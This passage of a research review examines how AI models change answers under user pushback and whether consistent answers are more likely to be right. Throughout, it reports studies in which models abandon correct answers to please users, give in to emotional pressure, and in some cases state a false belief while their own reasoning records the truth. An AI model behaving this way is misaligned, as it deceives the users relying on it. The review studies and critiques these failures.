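Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, turn part of this distinction into two scoring rules. In their example, a team leader tells the model that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The model should keep its position if she then writes "I need you to take my side", but change it if she produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to sabotage. Many older tests lack the second rule. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise one of them, SycEval, for labelling every change of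 answer as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

### How models weigh someone else's opinion

Two experiments compare models with Bayes' rule directly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B for the latitudes of 2,000 cities, with two options each. They then told it that another model, of stated accuracy, had picked the other option. The adviser didn't exist, which let them set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. If the model's confidence in its first answer is $p$ and the adviser is right with probability $a$, the confidence after opposing advice should be

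$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

A model that is 80% confident in its answer should lower its confidence to about 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, but should keep its answer. In general, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's initial confidence, because only then does its confidence in the original answer fall below 50%.

Gemma switched far too easily when the researchers hid its first answer from it. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than chance, yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, that threshold should have been 0.6 and 0.7, but it was 0.92 and 0.96. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting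 advice moved it only slightly too far.

When Gemma was shown its first answer, it changed it in 39% of the cases with opposing advice, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence even when the advice was blank. Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, but the extra confidence outweighed this and left it slightly overconfident in its first answer. Earlier replies are always visible in a chat, so a model's flip rate could look reasonable because these two faults cancel, and a different conversation layout might stop them from cancelling.

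*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) tested models on questions that often have no agreed answer, such as whether an action is moral. Models gave a probability in three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named person's opinion, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own ("I believe..."). The difference between the last two conditions measures how much of the shift occurs only because the opinion is the user's. For Llama 3.2 3B, the user's opinion added 0.62 to the log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it added 0.07, enough to raise it from 50% to only 52%.

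The user's opinion moved GPT-4o-mini's log-odds by 0.40, and a stranger's opinion moved them by 0.32, so about four fifths of the shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's. Without the stranger's opinion as a control, anyone comparing the model's answers before and after the user's opinion would have attributed the whole shift to a wish to please the user. The model may still have given the stranger's opinion too much weight.

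### Arguments for wrong answers

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to remove social pressure and test arguments alone. They first instructed a model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, they asked the model the question normally. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, with no user claiming to disagree, and asked again. Their measure is

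$$\text{flip rate} = \Pr(\text{final answer wrong} \mid \text{first answer right})$$

The 2,052 questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The second column below gives the flip rate when the argument was anonymous, and the third gives the rate when the prompt presented the argument as the model's own from an earlier session.

| Model | Anonymous argument | "You wrote this" |
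|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

When Nikeghbal and colleagues had models challenge one another, which model was challenged explained 77% of the variance in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12%. Longer arguments raised the flip rates of the two smaller Qwen models by about ten percentage points but had no clear effect on the most stable models.

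A flip rate of 97% is hard to defend as careful weighing of arguments, since some of the arguments were a single sentence. The lower rates are more ambiguous, because the models were given no sign that every argument was for a wrong option, and outside a test, someone who offers a reasoned objection is often right. The "you wrote this" condition is also misleading, because it suggests that the model had freely reached the other answer before, which would be a real reason to doubt its first answer. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the rates may be higher than users would see with reasoning on.

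### Repeated pushback

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models on factual multiple-choice questions. After each correct first answer, they sent eight scripted messages in random order, similar to those in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. GPT-OSS-120B gave up a correct answer at least once on 30 of 621 questions (5%), GPT-5.1 on 33 of 578 (6%), DeepSeek-R1 on 260 of 643 (40%) and Claude 4.5 on 347 of 664 (52%). Claude 4.5 also had the highest accuracy of the nine before any pushback, at 95%, so accuracy did not predict how well a model held its answers in this test.

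Many flips were temporary. For every model, the most common pattern was to give a wrong answer for at least two rounds and then return to the right one. A user who stopped during those rounds would have left with the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues sort the flips into five failure modes:

| Failure mode | What precedes or marks it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Simple questioning or disagreement | 338 |
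| Social conformity | Claims of expertise or consensus, or false agreement | 337 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Disappointment or insults | 278 |
| Reasoning fatigue | Answers that keep changing, or fail late on | 239 |
| Suggestion hijacking | A specific wrong answer from the user | 155 |

They conclude that the first two account for half of all failures. But four of the five modes are defined largely by which message came before the flip, so a mode that covers more messages will tend to have a higher count. Social conformity covers three of the eight messages and averages about 112 flips per message, while suggestion hijacking covers only one message, with 155 flips. Naming a specific wrong answer is therefore among the most effective ways for a user to make a model flip, even though suggestion hijacking looks like the rarest mode in the table.

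Some of the nine models were also more accurate on average during the pushback than on the original questions. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 83% to 99%. Li and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra rounds to recover from errors. A simpler explanation is that the follow-up rounds began only from correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would have scored 100% in those rounds.

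Their data also raise a problem with having models follow Bayes' rule. The rule starts from the model's confidence in its answer, but in these reasoning models, confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can't give an objection the proper weight if its confidence is such a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

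### Conversations of up to 25 turns

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns (each a user message and a reply). Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who sincerely holds a false belief, never concedes, and must make a new argument each turn. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in at turn 12, even though its written reasoning for that turn described agreeing as a lie.

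The benchmark has 100 questions with a false factual assumption and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A model "collapses" when it asserts the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. A first reply that fails to state the correct position also counts as a collapse. This rule added 2 to 8 points to the four commercial models' collapse rates on the factual questions.

| Model | Facts, by turn 5 | Facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
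|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base version | 68% | 77% | 5% | 8% |

These rates could only rise with time, because each conversation ended at the first collapse. Li and colleagues' models often returned to the right answer later, which SPINE cannot record. Few people will argue about something like traffic lights for 25 turns, so the figures for turn 5 are probably closer to ordinary use, and they are already high for factual questions. The rates also depend on how the simulated user replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20% when fixed scripts replaced adaptive replies.

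Tang and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that the models were not simply persuaded by the new argument the user had to offer each time. First, emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic and 22% for plain disagreement, although a user's feelings are not evidence about how traffic lights work. (The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotion when a model was already wavering.) Second, four of the models produced readable reasoning, and that reasoning still contained the correct position in between 50% and 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could check, depending on the model and the kind of question. In those cases, the model wrote down the right answer and then told the user the opposite, so it had not updated on evidence.

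### Models as graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' output, for example as safe or unsafe. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on 14 grading tasks, using items that graders were likely to be unsure about. When the researchers made trivial changes to the prompts, such as adding a random string of characters to the instructions or reversing the order of two arguments, verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time. Verdicts changed 25% to 71% of the time under scripted pushback, and 62% to 91% of the time when another model argued for ten turns, adapting its arguments as it went.

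Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest flip rate of the nine models under trivial prompt changes, at 2%, but the fourth highest under sustained pressure, at 44%. A low flip rate on repeated or slightly altered prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep its answer when a user argues with it. This matters for any benchmark that, like CAI-Bench, excludes pushback from its main score.

The most effective opening message falsely claimed that three independent reviewers all disagreed with the verdict. If the claim were true, changing the verdict would often be right. Suppose a grader is 90% sure of a two-way verdict, and three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, all disagree with it. The odds in favor of the verdict fall from 9 to $9 \times (0.3/0.7)^3 \approx 0.71$, so the grader should now give it only a 41% chance of being right. The grader's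 mistake is believing an unverified claim, which is as much a security problem as a reasoning problem.

*Jagged Judges* also reports that changes under pressure were almost always "net-corrupting", meaning that more verdicts moved away from the correct label than towards it. That is a good reason not to let anyone argue with a grader, but it doesn't show that right verdicts are easier to overturn than wrong ones. If a grader is right on 80 of 100 two-way verdicts and changes 40% of them at random, it will spoil 32 right verdicts and fix 8 wrong ones. Any grader that is right more than half the time will spoil more verdicts than it fixes if it changes them at random.

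### Rewarding both firmness and correction

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 hard mathematics and reasoning questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!". We can calculate from their counts how often each model abandoned a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
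|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Every answer got the same challenge, so neither message contains any evidence about the particular question. A message can still prompt a model to check its work, and Gemini 3 Pro seems to have done so, because it corrected wrong answers far more often than it abandoned right ones. Llama 4 Scout did both at similar rates, which looks more like guessing again.

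GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its right answers in this test after a single "Are you sure?", while in Li and colleagues' test it gave up a right answer on 13% of questions over eight messages. The questions were harder in the first test, and the settings may have differed. A flip rate measured on one set of questions is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another.

Saadat and Nemzer combine firmness and correction in one score. They give each question two points if the answers before and after the challenge are both right, one if only one is right, and none if both are wrong, then scale the total to 100. The score is therefore the average of the accuracy before the challenge and the accuracy after it. A model that loses ten right answers and corrects ten wrong ones scores the same as if it had changed nothing, although Saadat and Nemzer write that the score reflects how answers change and not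 just the final accuracy.

### Why a stubborn model can score well

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and a user then questions every answer. The flexible model changes 10 right answers to wrong and 12 wrong answers to right. The stubborn model repeats its first answers.

| | Flexible model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers lost | 10 | 0 |
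| Wrong answers corrected | 12 | 0 |
| Right at the end | 82 | 80 |
| Flips between right and wrong | 22 | 0 |
| Flip rate among answers right at first | 12.5% | 0% |
| Saadat and Nemzer's score | 81 | 80 |

The flexible model ends up more accurate, but it looks less consistent by either count of flips. A test that starts only from correct answers makes this worse because it leaves out the 12 corrections. On that test, the flexible model flips 10 of 80 answers and the stubborn model flips none.

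More generally, let $p$ be the model's accuracy at first, $l$ the share of right answers it loses and $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects. Pushback changes its accuracy by

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,l$$

A test that starts only from correct answers measures $l$ but gives no information about $c$. A model can always get the best possible score, $l = 0$, by repeating its first answer whatever the user writes, even if it was right on only one question in a hundred.

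*Who Flips?*, the nine-model study and SPINE all have this limitation. SPINE does penalise a model for getting the first answer wrong, but the simulated user is always mistaken, so a model is never penalised for ignoring the user. The base version of Olmo 3, which has had no training as an assistant, often got stuck repeating one fixed reply. The judge counted this reply as holding firm if it included the correct position, and the model had the lowest collapse rate of the seven on stereotypes, at 8%. Tang and colleagues warn that this figure reflects a failure to engage, not resistance.

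Stubbornness isn't always a bad policy, though. Pushback improves accuracy only if $c/l > p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's initial accuracy, $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and $l$ is the share of right answers it abandons. At 80% accuracy, $c/l$ must exceed 4, and the flexible model's ratio is $60\%/12.5\% = 4.8$. At 95% accuracy, it must exceed 19. When a user expresses doubt but adds no information, repeating the answer may well be the best an already accurate model can do. Stubbornness becomes a problem when the user has something to add, such as having stopped taking warfarin, and a test in which the user is always wrong leaves those cases out.

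### Is yielding to bare insistence a fault anyway?

Defenders of these tests can reply that a model should not change its answer to a medical or legal question because the user sounds annoyed, whatever the effect on overall accuracy. If accuracy happens to rise from 80 to 82, that is luck, and a different group of users could just as easily lower it. The users most likely to insist are also those who strongly want a different answer. If a patient wants to be told that her symptom is harmless, a model that gives in to her is no better than having no adviser.

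In *BASIL*, some models gave too little weight to the evidence in the prompt, and a user's opinion then pushed them towards the probability they should have reached at the start. Atwell and colleagues call this being "right-for-the-wrong-reason" and do not count it as an improvement in reasoning. The gain in accuracy is also nearly automatic, because anything that raises an estimate that is too low will reduce the error unless it overshoots.

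We think the reply is correct about the ten right answers that the flexible model lost. Nothing in the user's message justified giving them up, and the corrections elsewhere don't help the people who asked those ten questions. A model that made the same 12 corrections and kept its right answers would have finished with 92 right answers. The reply is less convincing about the corrections. If "Are you sure?" led the model to check its working and find a mistake, it changed its answer because of the mistake, not because the user insisted. The flexible model corrected 60% of its wrong answers and lost 12.5% of its right ones, so it was probably doing some real checking.

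A test that starts only from correct answers can show whether a model yields to pushback, but it can't distinguish a model that weighs objections from one that ignores them. To do that, an evaluator has to include cases in which the user is right.

Pulipaka and colleagues did include such cases. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages. On average, the models gave in to pressure in 33% of the 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy, with a range from 14% to 46%. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the average to 5%. The judge never recorded a failure to update on new evidence, with or without that instruction.

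This suggests that a model can become much firmer without ignoring evidence. But no model broke the rule in 16 runs, so the rule may have been too easy to follow, and the scenarios were designed to elicit agreement with the user rather than stubbornness. Testing whether the firmer models ignore evidence would require harder cases, in which the user is right and the evidence is awkward to accept.

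## Is a model that answers consistently usually right?

A strong model's consistent answers are usually right, but most of its answers are right anyway. Consistency is informative only if an answer that stays the same when the question is reworded is more likely to be right than the model's average answer. How much more likely depends on why the answer stays the same. The model may have learned the correct answer, or it may have learned a false one that it repeats however the question is worded.

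### Two answers from one source

When a model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question, that is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement between independent sources, because both answers come from the same training. If two doctors independently diagnose the same rare disease, their agreement is strong evidence, because there are many possible wrong diagnoses and unconnected mistakes seldom match. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if one has read the other's notes, and the model's two answers are more like this case.

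Bayes' rule applies to a second answer just as it did to a user's objection. If the second answer agrees with the first, it multiplies the odds that the first is right by $\Pr(\text{agree} \mid \text{right}) / \Pr(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})$.

Suppose a model answers 80% of five-option questions correctly, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options. The odds that its first answer is right are 4 to 1. If its errors are independent, a second answer agrees with a right first answer 80% of the time and with a wrong one 5% of the time. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by $0.80/0.05 = 16$, to 64 to 1, which is a 98.5% probability that the answer is right.

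Now suppose the second answer is a copy of the first nine times in ten and independent otherwise. The probability that the two agree is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$ if the first is right and $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.905$ if it is wrong. Agreement therefore raises the odds that the answer is right by a factor of only 1.08, and the probability by about one percentage point, to 81%.

A model can repeat a wrong answer without copying its earlier reply. If an evaluator sends a question twice in separate sessions, the model brings the same tendencies to it both times, even though the two replies are independent random draws for that question. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 75 right and always gives the same wrong answer to 15. On the other 10, it is right half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the four wrong options. Its accuracy is still 80%.

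Two of this model's answers will agree on about 93 questions, and the agreed answer will be right on 77.5 of them, or 83%. If the evaluator collects 15 answers to every question and keeps only the questions with unanimous answers, the share answered correctly is still $75/90 \approx 83\%$. Extra samples can't help with the 15 questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If its errors were independent, three agreeing answers would be right 99.9% of the time.

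A model must also do better than guessing for agreement to be evidence that its answer is right. If a model guesses at random among five options, two agreeing answers are right 20% of the time, which is no better than one answer, even though the guesses are independent. On misleading questions that the model gets right only 10% of the time, two agreeing answers are right 5% of the time, so agreement makes the answer less likely to be right.

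### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers who study testimony reached the same two conditions in a more general form. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), used probability theory to show that coherence among reports makes them more likely to be true only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each has some credibility individually. Even then, they showed, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable one.

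Courts come closer to a paraphrase test, because they often judge a single witness by whether her story stays the same. According to *Seeing and Believing*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, US juries are instructed to use consistency as a critical factor in judging an eyewitness's credibility. Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell (2009), in *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony*, contrast this legal view with a cognitive one, in which a person can remember some details of an event well and others badly.

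*Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) reports an experiment with repeated witness interviews. The number of contradictions between a witness's interviews helped predict their overall accuracy, but consistency about one kind of detail did not predict accuracy about other kinds. CREST's guide for interviewers, *When Does Inconsistency Matter?*, likewise advises that only certain types of inconsistency are linked to a higher risk of memory error.

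The same caution seems sensible for models. If a model always gives the same dose for a drug, that isn't evidence of how accurate it is on drug interactions, let alone tenancy law. A model's training data may also contain the same falsehood thousands of times, a problem that is less common among witnesses.

### A ceiling on validity

Psychometricians have a formula for the part of the argument that does work. As before, $X$ is an observed score, $T$ is the true score behind it and $\rho = \sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$ is the reliability. Let $Y$ be what the test is supposed to measure. If the random error is unrelated to $Y$, the correlation between the score and $Y$ is

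$$r_{XY} = r_{TY} \times \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = r_{TY}\sqrt{\rho} \le \sqrt{\rho}$$

because no correlation can exceed 1. Validity, measured as this correlation, therefore cannot exceed the square root of reliability. If a test has a reliability of 0.49, its scores can correlate with the target at no more than 0.7.

The formula sets an upper limit on how closely a score can track what it is meant to measure, but no lower limit. A tape measure gives highly repeatable readings of head size, but they would be nearly worthless as a test of legal knowledge. For models, the formula supports the common claim that consistency is a prerequisite, because an exam score that depends heavily on wording can't track a model's ability closely. It doesn't support the converse, that a score which barely changes must be tracking ability.

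### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models repeat a wrong answer. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked each one 15 more times, in the same wording and at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same as the original wrong one. They tested nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science.

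Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The share of errors that a model repeats therefore grows as the model improves. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 50 and 100, the large model is much more accurate, but the self-consistent share of its errors rises from a quarter to two thirds.

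This matters for semantic entropy, a popular way to detect errors without an answer key. It involves sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and computing

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If seven of ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, $H \approx 0.61$. If all ten mean the same, $H = 0$. A high value is supposed to be a warning.

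Tan and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The low figure follows almost directly from the definition. All samples of a self-consistent error agree, so its entropy is at or near zero. Right answers can hardly score lower, so a detector that looks for disagreement is unlikely to separate the two. The number of such errors and the performance of detectors that don't use agreement are more important results. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.69 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors also resemble right answers in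 their activations, though not completely.

These samples repeated the same question without rewording it, so some of the wrong answers might have changed under a different wording. In Fluri and colleagues' control with GPT-3.5-turbo, rewording a forecasting question produced about five times as many strong contradictions as repeating it. A paraphrase test should therefore catch some errors that repetition misses. But rewording will also change some right answers, so more changes don't necessarily make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

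*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared the two methods directly, using 16 models and six benchmarks. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Benchmark | Repeating the question | Paraphrasing it | Adding a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Long factual answers | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Writing code | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
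| Short factual answers | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Common sense | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| High-school statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain repetition on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that automatic paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which would make right answers look unstable. Their method keeps the question word for word and adds a sentence on the same topic before it. Before asking which record a singer released in 2019, for example, they say that an artist might release a record in any year. This method did best on every benchmark, though often by a small margin.

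How well consistency predicted correctness depended more on the subject of the questions than on the method of measuring consistency. With paraphrasing, consistency was a good sign of a correct answer in arithmetic but nearly worthless in statistics, where the model gave the same wrong answer to many questions however they were worded.

### Weak models and strong models

If consistency is a sign of accuracy, more consistent models should be more accurate. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested this with 34 models and about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question. The researchers kept the answer options in the same order and took the option number that the model rated most probable as its answer.

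A typical model gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they hardly understand the question, but add that this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are wrong most often. In their accuracy table, the six weakest models come from several developers but have almost identical scores on each of the six benchmarks (22% on one, 25% on another, 23% on a third). A simpler explanation is therefore likely, which is that all six choose the same option number every time. They would then be perfectly consistent, but right only on the questions where that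 option is correct.

Models like these probably account for much of the negative correlation. They could mislead anyone who ranks models by consistency alone, but an evaluator could detect them by shuffling the options.

The positive correlation among the larger models is partly a result of arithmetic. A model's error rate must be at least half its contradiction rate, so a model with 95% accuracy can contradict itself on at most 10% of pairs. At 30% accuracy, this bound sets no limit, so a model's answers may agree nearly always or hardly ever.

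A model can therefore easily be consistent and wrong, but it cannot be both very accurate and very inconsistent. In Faghih and colleagues' test on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, five models got 94% to 95% of the original questions right, and each gave both right and wrong answers in 15% to 17% of its paraphrase sets. The least accurate model got 63% right and gave mixed answers in nearly half of its sets.

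Consistency is therefore a useful signal among models already known to be strong, but it is misleading among weak ones. This limits its value as a replacement for an answer key, because an evaluator needs some measure of accuracy to tell whether a model is strong. The 0.79 figure also comes from only eight or nine models, each counted once per benchmark, and the least accurate averaged 72%.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this correlation holds across the leading models of 2026. Newer evidence addresses a question that matters more to a user, which is whether a particular answer is more likely to be right if the model gives it consistently. A correlation between models can't settle that, because strong models might be more consistent overall even if each one's consistent answers were no more likely to be right than its inconsistent ones.

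### Consistent answers from newer models

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams for analysts. They took 200 questions from each of four datasets and changed each question in up to ten ways, such as by paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. Each kind of change produced three variants, which they compared with the original. That made 23,170 sets of answers. Scaled to 1,000 sets, the results were:

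| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 845 | 52 | 94.2% |
| Inconsistent | 68 | 35 | 66.3% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. If a bank accepted only consistent answers, it would keep 90% of all answers and cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 60% of all errors were consistent. But about 90% of all answers were consistent, and the errors would have matched that rate if consistency carried no information. A consistent answer was therefore more likely to be right than an inconsistent one. The bank still has reason to worry, because 52 of the 87 errors would pass its check, and asking the model again would be unlikely to reveal them.

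They also argue that a stricter cut-off wouldn't help, since the rate of consistent errors is almost the same whether the cut-off is 0.6 or 1. For multiple-choice questions, this follows from how they calculate the score. Four answers score 1 if all agree and 0.59 if three do, with no possible score in between, so their cut-off of 0.8 already requires full agreement. A stricter test would need more variants, and the experiment doesn't show what effect that would have.

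*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 models on much harder questions. Participants in a graduate computer science course, 53 in all, asked the models the same questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. In a smaller rerun with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 model but no more accurate.

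The finance and science results look very different, mostly because one set of questions was harder. Bayes' rule allows a fairer comparison because it separates the model's accuracy from what consistency adds. A value of 1 in the last column below would mean that consistency adds no information about whether an answer is right.

| Model and questions | Right overall | Right when consistent | Odds multiplied by |
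|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 91% | 94% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, GPQA | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

In the five-option example, one independent answer that agreed multiplied the odds of being right by 16, and three would have multiplied them by about 4,100. A second answer that was nearly a copy multiplied them by 1.08. The measured multipliers are between 1.2 and 1.9, even though the finance test used four answers and the science test used 50. By this measure, a model's repeated answers are much closer to copies than to independent answers.

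The table also shows why a consistency threshold chosen for one set of questions can't be reused for another. If consistency multiplies the odds of being right by 1.5, a 90% chance of being right rises to 93%, and a 40% chance rises to 50%. A hospital that accepts every consistent answer would accept the answers with a 50% chance of being right along with those at 93%.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix this. On the statistics questions, Wu and colleagues found that paraphrase consistency was a better sign of correctness in larger Llama 3.1 models, scoring 0.48 with 8 billion parameters, 0.54 with 70 billion and 0.76 with 405 billion. But it scored only 0.42 for Mistral Large and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both capable models, so their consistent answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, may also weaken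 the signal. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on raw models and 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones.

### Hard and misleading questions

If agreement counts against an answer when the model is usually wrong, consistency should be least trustworthy on the hardest questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) has some evidence of this from four models working as agents, which take a series of steps to find an answer. Consistency here meant taking nearly the same steps on every run. Overall, consistent runs were right more often for all four models.

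On the 36 hardest of the 200 questions, this pattern reversed for three of the four models. The models were consistent in 61 cases, and the automatic scorer marked 52 of those wrong, though only about 70% of the 52 seem to have been actual errors. A high error rate was inevitable because the questions counted as hard if most models got them wrong. The reversal is stronger evidence than the error rate, but it comes from few cases.

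A misleading detail in the question can have a similar effect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam five times, with a red herring added to some versions of the questions. The red herring lowered accuracy, but the models' answers stayed about as repeatable as they were without it.

Consistent errors are a particular problem for adversarial rephrasing. If a patient's false assumption misleads a model the same way each time, an evaluator who compares ten wordings that all contain the assumption will find perfect agreement. The error can show up as a contradiction only if the evaluator also includes a wording without the assumption, as CAI-Bench does. Even then, the comparison will miss the error if the model's answer to that wording rests on the same assumption.

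### What reasoning does to errors

Reasoning at length before answering made Qwen 3 more consistent in Faghih and colleagues' tests. Some of that gain may come from errors becoming more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on and off. The switch doesn't change the model, so differences in training can't explain the results.

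Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. Althoubi then computed the chance that two wrong answers to a problem were the same. If $n$ of the eight answers are wrong and $n_a$ of those give the particular wrong answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

In the five-option example, errors were spread evenly over four wrong options, so this chance was one in four. GPQA Diamond questions have three wrong options, so an even spread would give one in three. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the figure was 0.65 without reasoning and 0.77 with it. Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13.

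A model gets more problems right when it reasons, so the ones it still gets wrong may be harder. To check this, Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The figure still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

Reasoning still improves accuracy. Without it, the models got most of their answers wrong on an average of 37% of problems, compared with 14% with it. The remaining errors are fewer but harder to catch by asking again, and Tan and colleagues found the same with larger models. When a developer reports that a new version contradicts itself less, some of the improvement may come from right answers replacing wrong ones, and some from wrong answers that no longer vary. The consistency score alone can't show how much comes from each.

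### Asking a different model

A different model might catch the errors that a model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They then trained an error detector that also used a second model's internal activations, which raised its AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.86 to 0.79–0.93.

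Whether 9.6% is low depends on how often Llama makes such errors overall. If it made them on 3% of all questions, 9.6% would be about three times the rate expected by chance. Even so, about nine in ten of Qwen's repeated errors would still be open to challenge.

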